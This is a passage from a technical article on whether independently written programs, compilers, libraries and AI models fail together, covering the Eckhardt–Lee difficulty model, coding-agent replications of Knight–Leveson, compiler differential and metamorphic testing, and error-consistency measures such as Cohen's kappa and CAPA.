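They also never claimed that voting was useless, since it removed most of the failures. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1. Littlewood and colleagues add that some votes of three did worse than some single programs.

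### How hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that having some inputs harder than others is enough to make programs fail together, even if the teams that wrote them share no textbook or misunderstanding. They treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that teams might write for a specification. They measure the difficulty of an input *x* by θ(*x*), the share of these programs that fail on it.

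The chance that two programs fail together follows in three steps:

1. Fix an input *x*. The teams work separately, so the two draws are independent, and both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
2. In use, the input varies. The overall chance that both fail is therefore the average of θ(*x*)² over all inputs, written E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

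*P*(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The first term, (E θ)², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second, the variance of θ, is positive unless every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so on average two programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher.

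Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of these and on no others. The second program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. But when the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 50% chance of failing too. If they give the same wrong output whenever both fail, comparing them misses half of the first program's failures. If their failures were independent, it would miss only 1 in 200.

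Voting does not help in this example. The probability that a majority of three programs fails on an input is 3θ² − 2θ³, which is still 0.5 when θ is 0.5. On harder inputs, voting makes failure more likely. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it about 65% of the time, and adding more programs brings the figure closer to 100%.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which a single program fails twice in 10,000 uses on average and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion, but it takes 17 when the calculation includes the variation in difficulty between inputs.

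The model counts joint failures whatever their cause, so programs can fail together without containing the same fault. This fits Knight and Leveson's observation, in their reply, that many of the faults behind the joint failures they found looked unrelated, and that some were in quite different parts of the programs.

But the model describes averages over all the programs that teams might write, so a particular pair may share no failures. Engineers usually can't measure θ either, because that would take many programs for the same task. They have to measure how often their own versions fail together, and they can't do even this for the rarest failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

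### Using different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

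*P*(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose programs written by method A fail half the time on one 1% of inputs, and programs written by method B fail half the time on a different 1%. Each program still fails with probability 0.005, but the two never fail together. However, if just 1 in 100 of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, the chance of joint failure is 0.0001 × 0.5² = 0.000025, the same as if they failed independently. Any greater overlap makes joint failures more common than under independence.

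There is little evidence that real methods differ this much. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, though they call the second case contrived. They still recommend mixing methods for a system of two programs that fails only if both do. If the methods are equally reliable, such a system is more reliable on average than one built with a single method, even when the covariance is positive. But if one method produces much worse programs, the mixed pair can be less reliable than two programs written with the better method. There is no such general rule for systems in which three programs vote, and mixing methods can make those systems less reliable.

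Keeping teams apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to find. Boeing decided against developing multiple versions of the same software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. It relied on that communication to find errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise have inherited.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

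N-version programming was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, with 23 models and three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal), which gave 69 configurations. They gave each configuration the original specification and asked it to write one program. Forty-eight configurations wrote programs that passed the 200 entry tests. Of the other 21, 12 did not deliver the required program, five wrote programs that crashed immediately and four wrote programs that gave wrong output. The researchers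 then ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a new reference program.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | 115.36 |
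| Test statistic | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Average failures, single program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Average failures, vote of three | about 40 | 130.99 |

The agents' programs also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and most of the faulty ones made the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains the points can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. If the allowed radius is 3, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

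Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like a geometry error than a result of ambiguity. A smaller group of failures is a better example of ambiguity. In these, programs measured an angle in one of two ways that, like the students' cosines, are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

Changing the language or the coding tool did little to prevent shared failures. The next table covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

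| Pair of programs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |
| Same coding tool | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different coding tools | 87 of 158 (55%) |

These counts imply that 16 of the 21 programs with failures failed on exactly the same set of inputs. The choice of tool did affect whether a program failed at all, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed on any of the million inputs. But when two programs from different tools both had failures, the failures were identical more often than not. This pattern suggests a *common-mode failure*, in which several systems fail together from one cause. Overlap in the models' training data is one possible cause, but the experiment did not test it.

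### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. They formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and counted how often at least two members failed on the same input. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a vote of three. Among single programs, 56% had no failures, compared with 68% of groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

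This helps, particularly when a user cannot tell which programs are faulty. But much of the fall in the average comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

The agents' programs look closer to independence than the students' did by the test statistic, but voting cut their average number of failures by a factor of only about 3, compared with about 17 for the students. One reason is that an input counts as one joint failure whether two programs fail on it or sixteen do. About a quarter of the groups of three contained at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, and voting in those groups could not correct any of the failures the 16 shared.

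### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification might contain one unusually tempting mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and their failures are independent, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should share 0.8 failures.

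About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this, and the figure rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess may come from differences in difficulty between tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than from specific mistakes the models share.

To look for shared mistakes directly, the researchers read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, which required tracing connections across a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same flaw: they used overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored its layout. Because the flaw made different programs fail on different inputs, comparing the programs could still have exposed some of these errors.

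Voting helped only slightly. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The researchers also calculated how much of the improvement expected under independence the votes achieved:

| Programs in a vote of three | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
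| Same style of prompt | 41% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% |

Using different models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. But even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached only 0.97, below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS reached alone. Most of the twelve models were smaller or older than those in Ron and colleagues' experiment, and none was among the largest available, so the exact percentages may not hold for stronger models.

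## What do comparisons between compilers, protocols and software libraries miss?

C compilers offer another test of whether separately written programs fail together. Many teams have already written compilers for the same language standard, so testers can compare them without paying for new versions. The compilers seem to fail together far less often than programs written by students and coding agents, but comparing them can reveal only some of their bugs.

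### Hundreds of bugs from majority votes

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs for comparing compilers, as McKeeman's system had done. Each program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the tester compares three or more compilers and their checksums differ, the tester blames the minority.

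Comparing compilers works only if the test program has one correct meaning. The 1999 C standard leaves the effect of some operations, such as dividing by zero, undefined and lets compilers choose the order of others. Csmith avoids these operations, so a disagreement between compilers should mean a bug.

In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compiler projects. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

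Yang and colleagues checked the failing programs by hand and never found one where the majority of compilers was wrong, though that is possible. They had not seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output either. They attribute this to most compiler bugs arising in optimisation, when a compiler rewrites its internal version of the program. These internal versions differ greatly between compilers, whereas Knight and Leveson's students all worked directly from one specification.

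The researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected an error that every compiler shared, because their evidence comes only from programs on which at least two compilers disagreed. That evidence suggests that unrelated bugs are unlikely to coincide, but it can't rule out a cause that affects every compiler. Csmith also generated no floating-point arithmetic, a source of several documented shared errors.

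### A three–three split

In July 2011, Csmith produced a program that divided six compilers evenly. John Regehr (2011), one of its developers, asked for help on a mailing list. The program came down to one comparison:

`-3 >= (0, s.f1)`

Here `s.f1` is a *bit-field*, a variable that occupies only part of a normal integer's space. It has a single unsigned bit, which contains 0. The comma operator evaluates both values in the brackets and keeps the second, so the program compares −3 with 0. The answer depends on how the compiler converts the two numbers before comparing them:

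- A signed integer can hold both possible values of the bit-field, so C normally converts the field to a signed integer. The comparison is then −3 ≥ 0, which is false, and the program prints 0.
- If the comma operator turns the field into an ordinary unsigned integer, C converts −3 to unsigned as well. With 32-bit integers it becomes 2³² − 3, or 4,294,967,293. This is greater than 0, so the program prints 1.

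GCC and two research compilers, KCC and CompCert, gave 0, while LLVM's Clang and the Intel and Microsoft compilers gave 1. Regehr was fairly sure that the program had one correct answer, but C programmers disagreed about whether the special rule for bit-fields still applies after the comma operator.

There are 20 ways to choose three of these six compilers. Whichever answer is right, the wrong one would have the majority in ten of those groups. In nine of the ten, a majority vote would mark the one correct compiler as faulty. In the tenth, all three compilers would give the same wrong answer, so the tester would see no problem.

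The compilers that agreed did not necessarily make the same mistake. Microsoft's compiler still gave 1 without the comma operator, when the rule for bit-fields clearly applies, so its answer came from a more basic bug rather than from the disputed interpretation.

Csmith's developers had added support for the comma operator only the day before. The previous three years had therefore produced no split votes partly because of which C features they had tested.

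### When both compilers round twice

In the next example, two compilers convert a number to the same wrong value because of *double rounding*, which means rounding a number to an intermediate precision and then rounding the result again. Exploring Binary's *Double Rounding Errors in Floating-Point Conversions* introduces it with the decimal number 7.23496. Rounding this number directly to three digits gives 7.23. Rounding it to five digits first gives 7.2350, which is exactly halfway between 7.23 and 7.24. The usual rule for ties chooses the even last digit, so the second rounding gives 7.24.

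Computers do the same in binary. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, and a double-precision number has 53. Exploring Binary tested a number that equals

*N* = 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ − 2⁻⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5000000894.

The two single-precision numbers nearest to *N* are 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ and 0.5 + 2⁻²³. Their midpoint is 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵, and *N* is just below it, so the correct result is the lower number. But double-precision numbers of this size are 2⁻⁵³ apart, and *N* is only 2⁻⁵⁵ from the midpoint, so rounding to double precision gives the midpoint. The second rounding, to single precision, is then a tie, and ties go to the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the upper one.

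In C, a programmer can add the letter *f* to a number to request single precision. Exploring Binary stored *N* in a single-precision variable with and without the letter:

| How the program writes *N* | GCC | Visual C++ | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| with *f* | 0.50000006 (correct) | 0.50000012 | disagreement |
| without *f* | 0.50000012 | 0.50000012 | agreement |

The first row shows a bug in Visual C++, which Microsoft acknowledged but declined to fix in its next release. In the second row, neither compiler gives the single-precision number nearest to *N*. C treats a number without the letter as double precision, so the compilers may be following the language correctly. But a tester who wanted the nearest value would not discover the error by comparing them. Exploring Binary found it by working out the exact binary digits of *N*.

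More intermediate precision makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) describes the numbers at risk as a small interval beside the midpoint, half as wide as the gap between intermediate values, which shrinks with added precision but never reaches zero. In *When Double Rounding is Correct*, Saiki, Zorn and colleagues (2026) prove general conditions under which rounding twice is safe. They also identify combinations of rounding rules for which no intermediate format is precise enough.

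Even a library with no errors of its own can lead to wrong results. CR-LIBM calculates functions such as logarithms and always returns the correctly rounded double-precision result. But *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that some of its results for ln(*x*), log₁₀(*x*), 2ˣ and sinh(*x*) become wrong when rounded again to single precision. The double-precision libraries from GNU and Intel also gave some wrong single-precision results for these four functions.

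The three libraries need not have failed on the same inputs. But if the correct double-precision result is midway between two adjacent single-precision numbers, and the tie rule rounds it the wrong way, every library that returns that result will give the same wrong single-precision answer. More accurate double-precision libraries are therefore more likely to share the error on these inputs. Checking all single-precision inputs against correctly rounded answers can expose it.

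### Why separate implementations share bugs

An unclear standard can lead several teams to implement the same questionable behaviour, and the standard may then change to match. In C, dividing the smallest possible integer by −1 gives a quotient too large to represent, but the remainder should be 0. The 1999 standard did not explicitly make the remainder operation undefined, yet Yang and colleagues note that most compilers treated it that way. The next version of the standard adopted that rule. Csmith avoids the operation, so it never tests how compilers handle it.

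Copied code is a more direct cause of shared errors. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* compares the largest errors in several mathematical libraries. For some functions, different libraries had the same largest error on the same input, probably because they shared code. In an email about the comparison, enh (2023), a developer writing from a Google address, asked whether Apple's library, like Android's, was largely FreeBSD's. If so, comparing those three libraries would largely mean comparing FreeBSD's code with itself.

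Programs built with different compilers can also share a library. Exploring Binary's *Incorrect Floating-Point to Decimal Conversions* tested how programs built with four C compilers print floating-point numbers. Visual C++, Digital Mars C and MinGW, a version of GCC for Windows, all printed some numbers incorrectly, but GCC on Linux did not. GCC's results differed between the two systems, so the libraries it used are a likelier cause than the compiler. If the three that failed gave the same wrong digits for a number, a majority vote would accept those digits.

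Common hardware hid a rounding problem in the programming language Objective Caml. Older Intel processors have a floating-point unit, the x87, which normally rounds results to 64 significant binary digits before the program rounds them again to 53. Monniaux gives the example of dividing 1 by 1 − 2⁻⁵³. The correct double-precision answer is 1 + 2⁻⁵², but the x87 first gives 1 + 2⁻⁵³, which is halfway between 1 and the correct answer and then rounds to 1.

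A user of Objective Caml reported a bug after the language's two compilers gave slightly different results for the same program. The results differed on Intel-based Macs but not on Linux computers with the same kind of processor. The maintainers traced the difference to double rounding in the x87, the processor's older floating-point unit. Apple had configured its tools so that one version of the program used a newer unit, which rounds only once, while the other still used the x87. On Linux, both versions used the x87, so their results agreed and the double rounding went unnoticed.

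Two teams can also take the same shortcut. C lets a program round to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero. Exploring Binary's *Visual C++ and GLIBC strtod() Ignore Rounding Mode* converted 0.1 and −0.1 from text under all four settings. Visual C++ and glibc, the GNU C library, always rounded to the nearest number, so both got the same four of the eight conversions wrong. Comparing them would show no difference, but a metamorphic relation would expose the error in both. No binary floating-point number equals 0.1 exactly, so rounding it up and down must give different results.

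Some rules are easy to get wrong. Csmith found bugs in both GCC and CompCert that involved comparing signed and unsigned numbers, the same area of C that caused the three–three split. In *claude c compiler*, Regehr (2026) tested a compiler written by an AI model and found 11 bugs, several in the same kinds of conversion. He describes most of the 11 as mistakes a programmer might make without reading the standard closely.

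These bugs appeared in different test programs, so they are not shared errors in the strict sense. But they fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Regehr found the bugs with YARPGen, which generates test programs and predicts the correct output of each one. YARPGen can therefore detect an error that every compiler shares, unless its own prediction is wrong in the same way.

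### Certificates and training rules

Shared mistakes in network protocols can be security holes. A browser checks a website's identity with a *certificate*, which must come from another organisation that had the authority to issue it. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues built test certificates from randomly altered parts of real ones. They found 208 discrepancies, where some libraries accepted a certificate that others rejected.

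One of the most serious errors involved an old type of certificate, version 1, which has no field to show whether its owner may issue others. Two libraries, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL, let the owner of any valid version 1 certificate issue certificates for any website. An attacker could have used this to impersonate a bank. Comparing only those two libraries could have missed the error, but the study also included libraries that rejected certificates issued this way.

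Deep learning frameworks can share a faulty definition as well as faulty code. *Weight decay* means shrinking each of a neural network's weights slightly at every training step. In the simplest training method, adding a small multiple of each weight to its gradient, which determines how the weight changes, has the same effect. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2019) showed that the two are not equivalent in Adam, a popular training method that divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size. The division also reduces the added term, so weights with large gradients shrink too little.

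Common implementations of Adam used this method anyway, often under the name weight decay. If two frameworks both do this, their updates match, so a comparison between them passes. Loshchilov and Hutter found the problem by analysing the mathematics, and proposed shrinking the weights in a separate step.

### Testing one compiler with altered programs

Testers can also look for compiler bugs without a second compiler. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, start with a program *P* and a set of inputs *I*. A second program *Q* is *equivalent modulo inputs* to *P* if

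*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every input *i* in *I*.

The two programs may behave differently on other inputs, which makes suitable variants easy to create. The researchers' tool, Orion, runs *P* on the chosen inputs, records which statements never run, and deletes some of them at random. It then compiles both programs with the same compiler and compares their outputs on those inputs. Any difference reveals a bug, because deleting statements that never ran should not change the output. This is a metamorphic test in which the compiler is the system under test and the source programs are its inputs.

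One test from GCC's collection contained ten checks, each of which would stop the program if a value was wrong. Every compiler tested compiled it correctly. Since all the values were right, none of the stop commands ran, and Orion deleted five of them. The shorter code led Clang to apply an extra optimisation, which brought two other optimisations into conflict. Clang then left out instructions that set some of the values, and the program failed.

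In eleven months, the researchers reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of which made the compilers produce wrong code. Comparing compilers could also have caught the Clang bug, but only if the tester had tried the altered program.

Altering a program can reveal errors that comparing compilers would miss. Suppose *Q* is an altered version of *P* that should give the same output, and two compilers both handle *P* correctly but give the same wrong output for *Q*. Comparing the compilers reveals no error because they agree on both programs, but comparing the outputs of *P* and *Q* reveals the error in each compiler.

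Metamorphic testing can miss a bug that comparing compilers would catch. If a compiler gets −3 ≥ (0, `s.f1`) wrong, deleting statements that never run leaves the comparison in place, so the original and modified programs give the same wrong answer. Another compiler would expose the error unless it has the same bug.

### Measuring the strategies against each other

*RVISmith* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these strategies on the same bugs. The researchers tested how compilers handle *vector intrinsics*, built-in functions that let a program apply one operation to many numbers at once. Their tool generated random programs for GCC, LLVM and XuanTie, a compiler Alibaba built from the other two. They compared the results across compilers, across optimisation levels of one compiler, and across equivalent programs that loaded and stored data in different orders.

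They found 13 previously unknown bugs:

| Strategy | Bugs it could detect |
|---|---|
| Different compilers | 13 |
| Different optimisation levels | 13 |
| Equivalent programs | 4 |

Five of the 13 bugs produced wrong results, and the equivalent programs revealed none of these. The four bugs they did reveal all caused crashes, either in the compiler or in the compiled program. The equivalent programs differed only in the order of some operations, and He and colleagues suggest that better variants might reveal more bugs. Their result therefore does not show that Le and colleagues' method is weak.

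The total of 13 also leaves out any bug that all three strategies missed, so the table can't show what share of all the bugs each strategy detects. The compilers weren't fully independent either. GCC and XuanTie share code, which may be why both gave wrong results for some functions that let the programmer choose how to round.

RIF, an older tool for testing the same functions, calculated the correct answers itself instead of comparing outputs. But this limited it to less than 7% of the functions and one operation at a time. It found no bugs in a week-long trial in which RVISmith found several, though RIF also relied on an outdated draft of the specification. A tool that calculates the correct answers can detect errors that compilers share, but it may be able to check only a small part of what a compiler does.

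Even when compilers agree on a huge number of programs, the programs may be too similar to reveal the remaining bugs. In 2019, Regehr ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or wrong output. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson suspected that Csmith's precautions were limiting what it could find. Csmith surrounds arithmetic with safety checks to avoid undefined operations, and these checks can prevent a compiler from applying some optimisations.

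The researchers removed some of these precautions and used other tools to detect programs with undefined operations. They then compared compilers on the remaining programs and found seven new bugs that produced wrong code: five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler. Intensive testing with the original Csmith had found none of them.

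## How is the overlap between two systems' mistakes measured?

Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which several programs failed together and compared the total with the number expected if failures were independent. Researchers can do the same with AI models, but models are wrong far more often than those programs were, and their accuracies vary widely. To compare pairs of models, researchers therefore need a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also need test items with known answers.

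### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Even if they never make a mistake on the same question, the total is 80%. For two models with 50% accuracy and independent mistakes, the total is only 50%.

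Two models may have a high rate of being both right or both wrong on the same inputs only because both are accurate. A rate of 82% is no more than chance would produce for two models that are each 90% accurate, but it shows a large overlap in mistakes for two models that are each 50% accurate.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency* that corrects for this. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. The formula is

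κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If κ is 1, the systems are wrong on exactly the same items. If it is 0, their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and if it is negative, they overlap less.

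Suppose two models with 90% accuracy are right or wrong together on 92% of items:

1. By chance, the share would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.
2. Error consistency is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.
3. On the other 8% of items, one model is right and the other is wrong. The models are equally accurate, so each is the only one wrong on 4%.
4. Each model is wrong on 10% of items in total, so both are wrong on 6%. They share 60% of their errors, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

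Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a rate of copying between two systems with equal accuracy. If the second system copied the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of items and was independent of it on the rest, κ would equal that share. In the example, the models overlap as much as if one had copied 56% of its results from the other.

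Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard inputs alone can make systems fail together, so a positive κ does not prove that the systems have the same flaw. In the earlier example of two programs that each fail on a random half of the hard inputs, κ is about 0.50.

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. They used data from an experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They gave the same images to 16 standard neural networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

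People and networks make few mistakes on ordinary photos, so the main tests used altered images. These were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 mixed images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. An answer to a mixed image counted as correct only if it named the object that supplied the shape.

On all three kinds of image, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. κ between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and mixed images. The table gives some of the results for mixed images. ResNet-50 is a standard network, and CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system.

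| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The highest value for any pair of networks was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network with a different pattern of connections. Geirhos and colleagues warned that combining such networks might help less than people hoped, because combinations work best when their members make different mistakes. By this measure, a person would be a far more independent check on a network than a second network.

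### Newer vision models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. Most models still made mistakes on the same images, even when their training methods were quite different. Models trained on much more data were often more consistent with people, though still less so than people were with each other. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for models trained on images from the web, reports similar results, with κ between models and people ranging from 0.15 to 0.45.

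Imagen, a model that generates pictures, had one of the highest scores on the 2021 images, with a κ of 0.31. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made its mistakes more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the images before giving them to a version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which roughly halved the remaining gap between models and people.

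Changing the detail in CLIP's input changed which images it got wrong, even without retraining. Testers might make two models' mistakes less alike by giving each a different version of an image, but the researchers did not test this.

### How accuracy limits κ

Although the formula corrects for accuracy, κ still depends on it. Suppose model A is right on 90% of items and model B on 70%, and B is wrong on every item that A gets wrong. Both are right or both are wrong on 80% of items, compared with 66% expected by chance, so κ is 0.14/0.34, or about 0.41. If B also gave the same wrong answers as A, comparing them would reveal none of A's errors. Yet κ is lower than in the earlier example, where comparison would reveal at least 40% of them.

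Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, prove that if two accuracies differ by *d*, κ cannot exceed

(1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²).

In the 2020 results, ResNet-50 was right on 18% of the mixed images and people on about 78%, so *d* is about 0.6 and κ could not have exceeded about 0.12. The measured κ of 0.068 is more than half of that maximum, though it is far below the 0.331 between people. Pairs of people, and pairs of networks, had much closer accuracies, so their κ could be higher.

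Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. A model that becomes more accurate than people may therefore look less like them, even if it still finds the same images hard. κ is 0 when exactly one of the two systems is perfect and undefined when both are.

### Shared biases

Two systems can also have a high κ because they favour the same answers. Suppose half the photos in a set show cats and half show dogs, and two classifiers label every photo "cat". Both are right on all the cats and wrong on all the dogs, so κ is 1, even though neither classifier's answers depend on the photo. If one classifier labelled every photo "dog" instead, κ would be −1.

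Qian and colleagues tried to separate such biases from the way a system responds to individual images. Their measure, *decision variable correlation*, works as follows:

1. For each image, record the activity in one of a network's last layers, or in a sample of neurons in an animal's brain.
2. Take two categories, such as cars and chairs, and find the direction in this data that best separates them.
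3. Score each image by its position along that direction. An image near the middle is hard to classify.
4. Correlate the two systems' scores for images of the same category, then average the results over all pairs of categories.

A bias towards "car" moves the cut-off between the two answers but leaves the scores alone, so it does not raise the correlation.

The researchers compared 43 networks with recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a network and a monkey. Networks resembled each other about as much as the monkeys did. The researchers also calculated κ on the same data and again found no sign that networks were unusually alike. κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey.

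Qian and colleagues attribute the much higher values from 2020 to the way Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' outputs into answers. The networks chose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as particular breeds of dog, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of related classes to get an answer from the 16 broad categories. On the line drawings, this biased the answers heavily towards some categories. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose, the bias shrank and κ between networks fell significantly.

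This weakens the claim that the networks had learned to process images in the same way. But networks used with the original method did fail on the same images, and a tester who compared their answers would have missed some errors whatever the cause. A measure used for testing should therefore include shared biases, as κ does. Decision variable correlation is better for studying how systems process images, but it requires access to their internal activity, which users of commercial models rarely have.

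### How many items does a reliable estimate need?

Because κ depends on the models' mistakes, a small test can give a misleading value. If the two models with 90% accuracy answer 100 questions, each makes ten errors, and they share six. One more or one fewer shared error would change κ by 0.11.

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in κ by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the values. In simulations with 400 items, this range was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 study.

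When they then reanalysed that study, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Small differences in κ between models are therefore weak evidence that one model's mistakes are more like people's than another's.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. A model with 99% accuracy makes only about ten errors in 1,000 questions, so testers need far more questions or much harder ones. However, overlap on hard questions may differ from overlap in ordinary use.

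### Counting different wrong answers

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers the models give. If two models are wrong on the same half of the questions but always give different wrong answers, κ is 1, even though comparing their answers would expose every error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version for multiple-choice questions that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, rather than just its top choice. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as κ, but both terms change:

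- *Observed agreement* is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding the products. The result is then averaged over all questions.
- *Expected agreement* is q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(*n* − 1), where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and *n* is the number of options. Dividing by *n* − 1 assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

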